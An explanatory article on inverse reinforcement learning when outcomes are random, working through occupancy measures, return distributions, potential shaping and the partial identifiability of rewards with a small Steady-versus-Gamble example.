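# Distributional inverse reinforcement learning: recovering rewards from demonstrations when outcomes are random

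## What is inverse reinforcement learning, and where does chance enter?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it does. A reward function represents this goal by assigning a number to each situation, or to each action in a situation, with higher numbers for what the agent prefers. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward function, and an algorithm searches by trial and error for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL instead starts with the behaviour and infers the reward function. Researchers call the observed agent the expert, even when its behaviour is far from perfect.

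Stuart Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in 1998, in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*. Two years later, Andrew Ng and Russell derived three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. In the classic statement, which *Inverse reinforcement learning conditioned on brain scan* (2019) reproduces, the task is to determine the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the physical environment, including the agent's body. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes the task as finding the reward that best explains a set of recorded runs, given a description of the environment that lacks only the reward. "Best" needs a careful definition, because many different rewards usually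 make the same behaviour optimal.

### Why look for the reward at all?

Copying the expert's behaviour would be simpler than inferring a reward. With enough pairs of situations and actions, a supervised learning method can predict the expert's next action without assuming that the expert has a goal. But such a copy does not explain the behaviour. Ng and Russell had two uses in mind for IRL, which were explaining behaviour by finding the reward that a "natural system" optimises and acquiring skilled behaviour from a demonstrator. Russell had already suggested using IRL to model human and animal behaviour, whose rewards are hard to write down by hand.

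Another reason to infer rewards is to predict behaviour, especially in circumstances with no precedent. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives an example from structural econometrics, where economists have long worked on the same problem under another name. Denmark has one of the world's highest tax rates on new cars, and the rate has varied little, so a model that only summarised past purchases could not predict how buyers would respond to a cut. Gillingham and colleagues instead estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then simulated other taxes. In the simulations, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol left most citizens better off, raised more revenue and reduced carbon dioxide emissions.

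A reward also transfers to new conditions better than a policy, the rule for choosing an action in each situation. Arora and Doshi give the example of an environment whose noise level changes, so that actions misfire more or less often. The old policy may then be useless, with no straightforward way to repair it. The reward still ranks outcomes as before, and ordinary reinforcement learning can use it to produce a new policy. In an early and well-known application, researchers inferred an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features of flight and used the resulting reward to train a remote-controlled helicopter to perform advanced manoeuvres. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where a reward with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million trips, improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

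### The Markov decision process

Most IRL methods model the expert's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition probability p(s′|s,a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward r(s,a), and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action.

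In about the smallest MDP where chance matters, an expert begins in a state called Start and chooses between two actions. Steady leads to the state Middle, which gives a reward of 1. Gamble leads with equal probability to High, which gives a reward of 2, or Low, which gives 0. The run then ends.

A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state, for example "Steady with probability 0.7, Gamble with probability 0.3". This policy is Markovian because it depends only on the current state (and, where relevant, the time step). A non-Markovian policy also depends on the history. Someone who faces the choice twice, and gambles the second time only after winning the first, has a non-Markovian policy.

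The return Z is the discounted sum of rewards along one run:

Z = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

If γ = 0.9 and the payment arrives one step after the choice, the return is 0.9 for Steady and either 1.8 or 0 for Gamble. To keep the numbers round, the rest of the example uses γ = 1, which makes the return equal to the payment.

The value of a policy is its average return. V(s) is the value of starting in state s, and Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in s and following the policy afterwards. In the example, Q(Start, Steady) = 1 and Q(Start, Gamble) = ½·2 + ½·0 = 1, so an expert who cares only about the average return has no reason to prefer either action.

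When one action does have a higher value, an optimal policy takes it every time. Recorded behaviour is seldom so regular, and many IRL methods therefore assume a soft policy, which picks actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their value:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s,b)/σ), where the sum runs over all actions b

The scale σ controls how sharply the policy favours the better action. Since Steady and Gamble have equal values, a soft policy picks each one half the time at any σ. If Steady gave a reward of 2 instead of 1, a soft policy with σ = 1 would pick it about 73 per cent of the time, and one with σ = 0.5 about 88 per cent. The policy approaches the optimal one as σ shrinks to zero and a uniform random choice as σ grows.

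Rawat and Rust point out that computer scientists and economists justify this formula with different assumptions. In IRL, the expert is rewarded for randomising because its objective includes σ times the entropy of its policy, a measure of how spread out its choices are. With Steady and Gamble both worth 1 and σ = 1, the soft value of Start is log(e + e), about 1.69, and the extra 0.69 is the entropy of an even choice between two actions. Economists assume that the expert responds to circumstances the observer cannot see, so its choices look random to the observer even though it never randomises. Rawat and Rust favour the economists' interpretation because they see no clear reason why a person should care about the entropy of a policy.

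### What the occupancy measure records

The occupancy measure lists how often, on average, a policy visits each state and takes each action there. With a fixed number of steps, the entry for step h, state s and action a is just the probability that the expert is in s at step h and takes a. For runs without a fixed end, Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the discounted form:

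d(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s) π(a|s), where the sum runs over t = 0, 1, 2, …

An expert who picks Steady and Gamble equally often is in Middle half the time at the second step, in High a quarter of the time and in Low a quarter of the time. Multiplying each frequency by the corresponding payment and adding the results gives an average return of ½·1 + ¼·2 + ¼·0 = 1. The same calculation works in any MDP, so two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same average return under every reward function. This is much of the reason the occupancy measure is popular.

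In a second version of the example, Gamble always leads to the same state, Pot, where the payment is either 2 or 0, drawn afresh each time with probability 1/2. This makes no important difference to the expert, but it makes a large one to the observer, because IRL data contain states and actions but not payments.

| | Steady | Gamble, first version | Gamble, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| State after the choice | Middle | High or Low, half the time each | Pot |
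| Payment there | 1 | 2 in High, 0 in Low | 2 or 0, half the time each |
| Average return | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Return distribution | 1 for certain | 2 or 0, half the time each | 2 or 0, half the time each |
| Trace of the luck in the occupancy measure | no luck to record | High and Low each at ½ | none |

In the first version, an observer can see that half the gambles ended in Low. In the second, every gamble is recorded as Start, Gamble, Pot, so an observer can't tell from any number of recordings that some gambles paid nothing.

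Even the first version makes the occupancy measure look more informative than it is, because each run contains only one payment. Over longer runs, the measure gives how often each state occurs but not which states occur together in one run. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, therefore treat it as capturing the mean of the return distribution but missing features such as its variance.

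### Three sources of chance, and one thing that is not chance

As Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017) observe in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, transitions, rewards and actions can all make the return random. The randomness comes from the transition when Gamble leads to High or Low, and from the reward when it leads to Pot. It would come from the policy if the expert could choose between High and Low and tossed a coin to decide. The returns would again be 2 or 0, half the time each. So we can't tell from the return distribution alone which of the three sources produced it.

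Whether randomness belongs to the transition or the reward also depends on what the observer records. *Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Foraging Bees* describes experiments in which bees collected nectar from blue and yellow artificial flowers. One colour gave a constant reward and the other a variable reward with the same average, a choice very close to the one between Steady and Gamble. The bees strongly preferred the constant reward. If the experimenter records how much nectar each flower held, the randomness is in the transition to a full or an empty flower, but if the experimenter records only the colours, it is in the reward.

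Sometimes a more detailed log cannot be recorded. Wu and colleagues mention robots that handle fragile or deformable objects, where uncertain contact makes the reward vary for the same state and action. They also mention dopamine, which acts as a reward-related teaching signal in animals and varies markedly from trial to trial.

An observer's uncertainty about a fixed reward differs from randomness in the reward itself, although both can be described by a probability distribution. Suppose an observer knows that Pot pays the same amount every time but not whether that amount is 2 or 0, and gives each possibility a probability of 1/2. For a single visit, the forecast is the same as for the random payment. Over ten visits, the fixed reward adds up to exactly 20 or exactly 0, whereas ten independent draws add up to 10 on average and usually stay close to it. An expert who knew that Pot always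 paid 2 would keep choosing Gamble, and one who knew that it always paid 0 would never choose it, so a few demonstrations could show the observer which amount is correct. If the payment is instead drawn afresh each time, no amount of data removes its randomness.

The term "value distribution" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. In *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017) used it for the distribution of the random return, and stressed that they meant randomness in the agent's interaction with its environment, not uncertainty about that environment. *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses it for a learner's uncertainty about an average return, which arises because the learner does not know exactly how the environment behaves. Using "return distribution" for the first meaning avoids the confusion.

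### Comparing return distributions

Steady and Gamble have the same mean return, so we need something other than the mean to tell them apart. The cumulative distribution function F(z) gives the probability that the return is at most z. For Steady, F(z) is 0 below z = 1 and jumps to 1 there. For Gamble, it rises to ½ at z = 0 and stays level until z = 2, where it reaches 1. The two curves cross, so neither action first-order stochastically dominates the other, meaning that neither is better at every threshold.

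For each fraction v, the quantile function F⁻¹(v) gives the smallest value z such that at least a share v of outcomes are at or below z, meaning F(z) ≥ v. Steady's quantile function equals 1 for every v. Gamble's is 0 for v up to ½ and 2 above that.

The Wasserstein distance is the area between two cumulative curves. The curves for Steady and Gamble lie ½ apart from z = 0 to z = 2, so the distance is 1. The quantile functions give the same answer because they differ by 1 at every fraction v. The Wasserstein distance depends on how far apart the outcomes are, so it would drop to 0.01 if Gamble paid 0.99 or 1.01. Total variation distance compares only the probabilities of exact amounts, so it would stay at its maximum of 1.

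Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α looks at the bad end only. It is the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes:

CVaR = (1/α) ∫ F⁻¹(v) dv, with v running from 0 to α

Steady has a CVaR of 1 at every level. Gamble's CVaR is 0 at any level up to ½, because the worst half of its outcomes pay nothing. At α = 0.75 the worst outcomes include some wins, so its CVaR is about 0.67, and it approaches the mean of 1 as α approaches 1. Lazzati and Metelli show that if two return distributions are within a Wasserstein distance of ε, their means differ by at most ε and their CVaRs by at most ε/α.

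### Distributional reinforcement learning

Ordinary reinforcement learning computes values with Bellman's equation, under which the value of an action is the average immediate reward plus γ times the average value of whatever comes next. Distributional reinforcement learning drops the averages. Its central equation, in the form that Bellemare and colleagues gave it, is

Z(s,a) ≐ R(s,a) + γ Z(S′,A′)

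where ≐ means that the two sides have the same probability distribution, R is the possibly random reward, S′ is the random next state and A′ is the action that the policy picks there. All three sources of chance therefore have a place in it. Applied to Gamble with γ = 0.9 and no payment at Start, the equation takes the distribution "2 or 0, half the time each" and shrinks it to "1.8 or 0, half the time each". Averaging both sides gives back Bellman's equation. The idea is nearly as old as that equation, but earlier work had mostly used it for special purposes such as avoiding risk, and Bellemare and colleagues argued that the whole distribution deserved a central role. They proved that, for a fixed policy, repeated application of the equation to any starting guess converges on the true return distribution, with the largest Wasserstein error shrinking by at least a factor of γ each time. The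 guarantee fails when the algorithm is also improving the policy as it goes: the means still converge, but the distributions need not settle down. An agent built on the idea nonetheless achieved record results on a number of Atari video games. That agent received its rewards from the games. An observer in IRL has only states and actions, and has to infer R before the equation can say anything about the expert's returns.

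## Why do demonstrations not determine a single reward?

Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) state in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that different rewards can lead to the same behaviour, and that different behaviours can be optimal for the same reward. So even complete knowledge of the expert's policy does not determine the reward R, and a recording of states and actions usually reveals much less than the full policy. More recordings reveal more of the policy, but they do not rule out the other rewards that lead to the same policy. The reward in IRL is therefore what economists call partially identifiable, which means that unlimited data narrow it down to a set but not to one member of the set.

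### Many rewards fit one policy

The simplest reward that fits any behaviour is a constant one. If every state pays the same, no action is better than any other, so whatever the expert does is optimal. Ng and Russell dealt with this problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* by writing down exactly what optimality requires of a reward. Their basic case has a reward R(s) that depends only on the state, and an observer who knows the transition probabilities and the whole policy. Label the actions so that the expert takes action 1 in every state. Let P₁ be the matrix of transition probabilities under that action, and Pₐ the matrix under some other action a. The value of following the expert's policy is then

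V = R + γP₁V, which gives V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R

where I is the identity matrix. The expert's action is optimal if it leads, on average, to next states at least as valuable as those that any other action leads to. This gives one linear inequality for each state and each alternative action:

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

A reward makes the policy optimal exactly when it satisfies all of these inequalities. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that R = 0 always satisfies them, because it makes the left-hand side zero. This reward is useless because it makes every policy optimal. Any other constant reward also works, because each row of P₁ and Pₐ sums to one, so the constant cancels.

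In the Steady and Gamble example with even odds, suppose that the expert always chooses Steady. If m, h and l are the payments in Middle, High and Low, the inequalities come down to one:

m ≥ ½h + ½l

The three unknown payments have to satisfy only one condition. Payments of 1, 0 and 0 satisfy it, and so do payments of 1, 1.9 and 0, so the expert may value High almost twice as much as Middle or may not value it at all. Multiplying any solution by a positive number gives another solution. Komanduru and Honorio show that whenever some reward makes the expert's policy strictly the best, infinitely many do, even if we count rewards that differ only in scale as one.

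Ng and Russell's heuristic for choosing among the solutions maximizes the margin by which the expert's action beats the next best action, minus a penalty proportional to the total size of the rewards, with a cap on the size of each one. In the example, the margin is m − ½h − ½l. With a cap of 1 and a penalty below ½ per unit of reward, the heuristic gives 1 for Middle and −1 for both High and Low. With a penalty between ½ and 1, it gives 1 for Middle and 0 for the others, and with a higher penalty it gives 0 for all three. The observer's conclusion about what the expert wants therefore depends on which penalty the observer chooses.

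Komanduru and Honorio instead look for the smallest reward that keeps every margin above a fixed level. They prove that, with n states and k actions, on the order of n² log(nk) samples are enough to find a reward that generates the expert's policy under the true transition probabilities. This number also grows as the best achievable margin shrinks. The guarantee covers the behaviour that the reward produces, but the expert's own reward may still be quite different.

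A less obvious family of equivalent rewards comes from work on a different problem. Designers of reinforcement learning systems often add extra rewards for progress so that the agent learns faster, and some of these extras have made agents learn the wrong thing. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extras are safe. Take any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and change the reward to

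r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

where the average runs over the next state s′. This is potential shaping. The extras nearly all cancel over a run. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), and the second adds γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)), which takes back the γΦ(s₁) that the first step added. If the potential is zero where the run ends, only −Φ(s₀) is left, and no action can change that. So every policy loses the same amount, and the best policy stays the best.

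*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse: any change to the reward other than shaping or positive rescaling can lead to a suboptimal policy, unless we assume more about the MDP. Shaping is therefore the only addition to the reward that a designer can safely make without knowing the environment. The same theorem implies that an observer can't tell from the expert's behaviour whether its reward contains a shaping term.

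### What a soft policy reveals

An optimal policy shows which action is best but not by how much. A soft policy also shows the size of the difference, because its probabilities depend on it. At σ = 1, an expert who picks Steady 73 per cent of the time must value it about log(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1 more than Gamble. The observer still can't tell whether the expert gets this extra value immediately or expects it later.

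Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much this leaves open. At σ = 1, a soft policy satisfies log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), where V is the soft value. Since Q(s,a) is r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)], rearranging gives

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

with v = V. The observer can estimate π and the transition probabilities from enough data, but has no direct information about V. Cao and colleagues prove that v can be any function of the state whatsoever. For each choice, there is exactly one reward that makes the observed policy optimal and has v as its value function. Any two of these rewards differ by potential shaping, so shaping accounts for all of the ambiguity that a soft policy leaves.

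Counting unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state sum to one, so the policy gives only n(k − 1) independent equations, n fewer than the number of rewards. With 25 states and four actions, there are 75 equations for 100 unknown rewards.

Setting v to zero gives r(s,a) = log π(a|s), which Rawat and Rust call the trivial estimator. This reward fits the behaviour perfectly, but it describes an expert who ignores the future, because the value of every state is then log Σ π(a|s) = log 1 = 0. Cao and colleagues remark that many IRL methods tacitly assume such a short-sighted expert.

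A soft policy determines the scale of the reward only if the observer knows σ, since doubling both the reward and σ leaves every probability unchanged. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that adding the same amount to every reward is harmless only when the expert can't affect how long a run lasts. Suppose each step in a maze gives a reward of −1 until the expert finds the exit. If we add 2 to every step's reward, each step gives a reward of 1, and the best policy is to stay inside.

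Research in 2026 has generalised these results but has not removed the ambiguity. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the characterisation from finite state and action spaces to very general ones, including continuous spaces. For a fixed starting distribution and fixed transition probabilities, rewards that lead to the same behaviour differ by potential shaping and by arbitrary changes at state-action pairs the expert visits with probability zero. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that the same limit applies to recorded data, however rich the data are.

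The most complete classification comes from Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They let the reward R(s,a,s′) depend on the next state too, which adds a kind of ambiguity that exists only where there is chance. Suppose that choosing Gamble pays 2 on the way to High and 0 on the way to Low, with even odds. Paying 1 either way gives the same average, and so does paying 100 for High and −98 for Low. An expert who maximises the average return behaves identically under all three, so its demonstrations contain no information about how the reward varies with luck. Skalse and colleagues call this change S′-redistribution. They also asked what other kinds of data would leave open:

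| What the observer knows perfectly | Changes to the reward that the observer can't detect |
|---|---|
| Which actions are optimal in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal, including shaping and positive rescaling |
| A soft policy, with σ known | Potential shaping; moving reward between chance outcomes while keeping the average |
| Unlimited recordings of a soft policy | The same two, plus any change to transitions that the expert can't reach |
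| The exact return of every possible run | Shaping with a potential of zero at the start; changes to transitions that no run can reach |
| Noisy comparisons between any two pieces of a run | Changes to impossible transitions only |

The last row describes a person who repeatedly judges which of two pieces of behaviour is better and makes more mistakes when the two returns are close. These comparisons narrow down the reward far more than demonstrations do. They also narrow it down more than comparisons without mistakes, which give only the order of the returns. The frequency of mistakes shows how far apart two returns are, just as the probabilities of a soft policy show how far apart two actions are. Skalse and colleagues caution that the benefit depends heavily on unlimited data and on the mistakes following exactly the assumed formula.

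### Many policies fit one demonstration

So far the observer has known the expert's whole policy. Suppose instead that the observer has only one recording of the expert crossing a five-by-five grid from the top left corner to the bottom right. The expert walks along the top edge and then down the right edge, passing through 9 of the 25 squares, and the recording shows which of four actions it takes in each. A deterministic policy that agrees with the recording must take those nine actions, but it can take any of the four actions in each of the other 16 squares, so there are 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, such policies.

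If policies can be random, infinitely many could have produced the recording, including one that walks right from the first square only 60 per cent of the time. When Steady and Gamble have equal value, an optimal expert may choose either one, alternate between them, or toss a coin, and a recording of one choice doesn't reveal which of these it does.

The expert may also respond to past events that the recorded state leaves out. Consider again the expert who faces the choice twice and gambles the second time only after winning the first. If it always gambles the first time, and the state at the second choice doesn't include the earlier result, it gambles half the time in that state. An expert who tosses a coin at the second choice has the same frequencies. Comparing whole runs would distinguish the two if the runs show whether the first gamble won, but not if every gamble leads to the same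 state, Pot, whether it wins or loses.

Some of this ambiguity disappears with more data. Cao and colleagues note that a soft expert takes every action with some positive probability. If it can get from any state to any other, it eventually tries every action in every state, and the observed frequencies converge on its policy. But an expert who always takes the same route never enters the other 16 squares, so recordings after the first add no information about them.

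An inferred reward is supposed to fill this gap by predicting what the expert would do where nobody has observed it, but rewards that fit the same recording can lead to different predictions. One such reward gives 1 for reaching the far corner, and another gives 1 for each action that matches the recorded one. After a push from the starting square to the square below, an agent that follows the first reward keeps heading for the far corner, while one that follows the second steps back up to the edge and resumes the recorded route.

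### What goes wrong when the odds change

The ambiguity isn't always a problem. Skalse and colleagues point out that an observer who wants only an optimal policy for the same environment can use any reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. Similarly, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that inferred preferences don't have to be the expert's real ones if the aim is imitation and they help with it, but that whether they are real matters a great deal when the aim is to understand what a person wants.

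This ambiguity also matters when the reward has to work under new conditions, which was one of the main reasons for inferring it. Suppose Gamble now wins with probability 3/4, γ = 0.9, and the payments are still 2 in High, 0 in Low and 1 in Middle. Gamble is worth 0.9 · 3/4 · 2 = 1.35 and Steady is worth 0.9, so the expert gambles.

Shaping the reward with a potential of 1 on High and 0 everywhere else lowers the reward for leaving High from 2 to 1, because leaving subtracts that potential. Choosing Gamble now gives a reward equal to the discounted average of the next potential, 0.9 · ¾ · 1 = 0.675. The total value of Gamble is still 0.675 + 0.9 · ¾ · 1 = 1.35, so no demonstration at these odds can distinguish the two rewards.

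Then the odds of winning fall to 0.4, and someone uses the inferred numbers to predict the expert's choice:

| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for choosing Gamble | 0 | 0.675 |
| Paid in High | 2 | 1 |
| Value of Gamble at odds of 3/4 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| Value of Gamble at odds of 0.4 | 0.72 | 1.035 |
| Value of Steady | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Predicted choice at odds of 0.4 | Steady | Gamble |

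The shaped reward fails because the 0.675 is an average over the old odds. At the new odds, the same potential would be worth only 0.36 at the moment of choosing, which would give Gamble its correct value of 0.72. But an observer who has only the inferred numbers doesn't know that part of the reward for choosing Gamble came from a potential.

If the shaping term depended on the transition, equal to 0.9 on arrival in High and 0 on arrival in Low, its average would adjust automatically to the new odds. But the old demonstrations can't distinguish this term from a flat 0.675, because the two have the same average when the chance of reaching High is 3/4. Their averages differ only when that chance changes. Cao and colleagues can therefore be right that letting the reward depend on the next state adds no generality in a fixed MDP, and Skalse and Abate can also be right that it reveals important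 additional structure.

Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2026), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, write that if a method identifies the reward only up to shaping, counterfactual analysis, meaning prediction under changed conditions, is impossible. But Rawat and Rust report work by Kalouptsidi and colleagues and by van der Laan and colleagues showing that some counterfactual predictions survive the ambiguity. For example, suppose the odds stay at 3/4 and someone offers a fixed bonus for choosing Steady. The original and shaped rewards still differ only by shaping, so they predict the same response to the bonus. The response to a payment change of known size is therefore much safer to predict than the response to a change in the odds.

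### Information that narrows the set

Watching the expert at both odds would settle the matter. Suppose that the observer already knows every payment except g, the payment for choosing Gamble, and h, the payment in High. A soft expert's frequencies show how much more it values Gamble than Steady, and Steady is worth 0.9, so the observer can work out the value of Gamble at each set of odds:

g + 0.675h = 1.35 at odds of 3/4

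g + 0.36h = 0.72 at odds of 0.4

Subtracting one line from the other gives h = 2, and then g = 0.

Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this. Each of the two environments gives a formula for the reward that contains an unknown value function. The reward is the same in both, so setting the formulas equal gives nk linear equations in 2n unknowns, where n is the number of states and k the number of actions. Adding a suitable constant to each value function preserves the equations, so their rank is at most 2n − 1. If the rank is 2n − 1, the reward is unique up to a constant, and Cao and colleagues call the pair of environments value-distinguishing. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the failure of this condition in terms of shaping. The reward stays ambiguous if one potential in the first environment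 and another in the second turn it into the same shaped reward.

A second environment helps only where it differs from the first. Steady leads to Middle whatever the odds of Gamble, so an observer who didn't know the payments for Steady and Middle could not tell a reward for choosing Steady from one for reaching Middle. An expert with a different discount factor γ would help, because γ affects the later payment but not the immediate one. In problems with linear dynamics and quadratic rewards, Cao and colleagues find that two discount factors are always enough. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies the same idea with several experts who act in different environments but share a reward, which is a strong assumption to make about people in practice.

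The two environments also have to differ enough to give an accurate estimate of h. If the odds moved only from 0.75 to 0.74, the subtraction would give 0.009h = 0.018. An error of 0.01 in the estimated value of Gamble would then change h by more than 1. The equations would still have a unique solution, but finding it accurately would take a lot of data.

Observing an expert with a deadline can partly replace observing it in a second environment. With one step left, the expert's choices reflect only the immediate reward and any final reward. With more steps left, they also reflect later rewards, and the difference shows how much of an action's value comes later. Cao and colleagues extend a result by Kim and colleagues for environments without chance. They show when this difference identifies a reward that stays the same over time, given a known final reward. The expert must be able to reach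 every state after some common number of steps, and its actions must sufficiently vary the time it spends in different states. An environment that always alternates between two groups of states does not meet these conditions. With γ = 0.9, we could add 0.9 to every reward in the first group and subtract 1 from every reward in the second. Each pair of steps starting in the first group would then add 0.9 − 0.9 · 1 = 0, and the expert would behave as before.

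Economists who study discrete choice usually assume instead that they know the reward of one action in each state, called the anchor action. A model of when shops open might assume that a closed shop earns nothing. Putting the n known rewards into the formula of Cao and colleagues gives n equations for the n missing numbers in v. These equations determine v, which then determines every other reward. Magnac and Thesmar analysed identification in these models in 2002, and Kang and colleagues say that Cao and colleagues later rediscovered Magnac and Thesmar's condition for IRL. Given an anchor action, Kang and colleagues' method provably recovers the reward from recorded data without estimating the transition probabilities or assuming that the reward is linear in known features.

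Rawat and Rust call the anchor assumption "far from innocuous", and the gambling example shows why. There is no choice to make in High, so the only possible anchor is the payment there. An observer who assumes that High pays 1, when it really pays 2, will fit the behaviour at odds of 3/4 perfectly but infer a payment of 0.675 for choosing Gamble. This is the shaped reward that failed when the odds changed. An observer who overlooked the rent a closed shop still owes would make the same kind of error, and could not detect it from the quality of the fit.

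Restricting the form of the reward can also rule out some candidates. Shaping usually makes a reward depend on the action, because different actions lead to different next states. If we know that the true reward depends only on the state, we can rule out every potential whose average next value differs between actions. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* shows that the reward is then unique up to a constant if and only if every remaining potential is constant.

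Chance makes this condition harder to meet. Suppose the odds are even and the potentials are 1 for Middle, 2 for High, and 0 for Low and Start. Both actions then lead to an average potential of 1, so the shaped reward still depends only on the state. It is 0.9 at Start and zero everywhere else. An expert who values Middle at 1 and High at 2 therefore behaves just like one who doesn't care where it ends up. Cao and colleagues show that this ambiguity disappears if each state has at least as many actions with linearly independent transition probabilities as it has possible next states, and if the states are suitably linked. Start doesn't meet the first requirement because it has only two actions for three possible next states. Without chance, each action would lead to a single next state, and the observer could compare those states directly.

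Other restrictions limit the number of unknowns. Discrete-choice models often describe the reward by a formula with a few parameters. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes that the reward is sparse (zero almost everywhere) or that the table of rewards has low rank (a few patterns generate it). Each of these restrictions can make the reward unique, but that reward may be wrong if the restriction is false.

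All these methods also assume that the expert knows the odds. If it believes that Gamble wins with probability 0.4 when the true figure is 3/4, an observer who uses the true figure will infer that the expert values High at about 1.07 instead of 2. When the reward is obvious, researchers can instead infer the expert's beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that set the reward at 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it, and could then infer how servers believed serve direction affected their chances. Skalse and Abate report a more general obstacle, identified by Armstrong and Mindermann. If a method tries to learn both the reward and how the expert acts on it from the same behaviour, and prefers the simplest combination, there are always degenerate solutions. How the expert acts on a reward depends partly on its attitude to risk, which the examples so far have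 assumed to be neutral.

### Keeping the whole set

In 2021, Metelli and colleagues proposed estimating the feasible set, which contains every reward that makes the observed behaviour optimal, instead of selecting one reward. The set is unique even when many rewards fit the behaviour, so it makes sense to ask how much data it takes to estimate it accurately. Most early work assumed that the observer could interact with the environment and question the expert. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) developed a version of this approach for fixed recordings.

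A feasible set can still support definite predictions. Suppose an optimal expert gambles at odds of 3/4, and g and h are again the only unknown payments. The feasible set contains every pair for which g + 0.675h ≥ 0.9. If the odds rise to 0.9, Gamble is worth g + 0.81h, which is at least as much as before if h isn't negative. The expert therefore keeps gambling under every such reward in the set. If the odds fall to 0.4, the expert would choose Gamble under some rewards in the set and Steady under others, so the demonstrations don't determine the choice.

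Someone who has to act without knowing which reward is correct needs a rule for choosing a behaviour. Rewards in the feasible set can lead to different policies in a new environment, so Lazzati and Metelli's *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* uses a centroid, a kind of average reward, to choose the behaviour. Bayesian methods instead put a probability distribution over the candidate rewards to express the observer's uncertainty.

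## What does matching an expert's occupancy measure achieve?

A learner can perform as well as the expert without knowing which reward in the feasible set is correct, if it finds behaviour that earns the expert's average return under every reward in the set. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng took this approach in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), and a lot of later work builds on it.

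### Equal occupancies give equal average returns

The average return is a weighted sum of rewards, and the occupancy measure d supplies the weights:

average return = (1/(1 − γ)) Σ d(s,a) r(s,a)

where the sum runs over all pairs of a state and an action. If the expert's occupancy measure is d_E and the learner's is d_L, the gap between their average returns is therefore

(1/(1 − γ)) Σ (d_E(s,a) − d_L(s,a)) r(s,a)

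Every term is zero when the two occupancy measures are equal, and the gap in average return stays small when they are nearly equal. For example, with γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, frequencies that differ by 0.02 in total change the average return by at most 0.2.

Abbeel and Ng assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a car's speed and its distance from the car in front. The learner then only has to match the expert's average discounted total for each feature, which is much easier than matching thousands of frequencies. If the squares of the weights sum to at most 1, the largest possible gap between the expert's and the learner's average returns equals the straight-line distance between their lists of average feature totals.

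Ho and Ermon (2016) point out in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that this shortcut fails if the features leave out something that matters to the expert. Suppose that Gamble has even odds, that γ = 1, and that the only feature is the money paid, which is 1 in Middle, 2 in High and 0 in Low. An expert who always chooses Steady and a learner who always chooses Gamble then both have an average feature total of 1. But if the expert's true reward is 1 in Middle and High and 0 in Low, the expert's average return is 1 and the learner's is ½.

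### Entropy as a tie-breaker

Every mixture of Steady and Gamble matches the expert in this example, so the learner needs a rule for choosing one. Under the maximum-entropy principle, the learner selects the most random policy that meets the constraints, on the grounds that any other choice would require an assumption the data do not support. Here that policy is an even mixture, although the expert never chose Gamble.

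Brian Ziebart and colleagues brought this principle to IRL in 2008. Their original model did not separate the expert's choices from luck, which causes errors when transitions are random. Later versions use causal entropy, which counts only the randomness of the choices:

H(π) = average of Σ γᵗ (−log π(aₜ|sₜ))

If the learner has to match every entry of the occupancy measure, only one policy fits, so entropy is not needed to choose between policies. Entropy still helps to narrow down the reward, because a learner that maximises return plus entropy follows a soft policy with σ = 1, and that policy determines the reward up to potential shaping.

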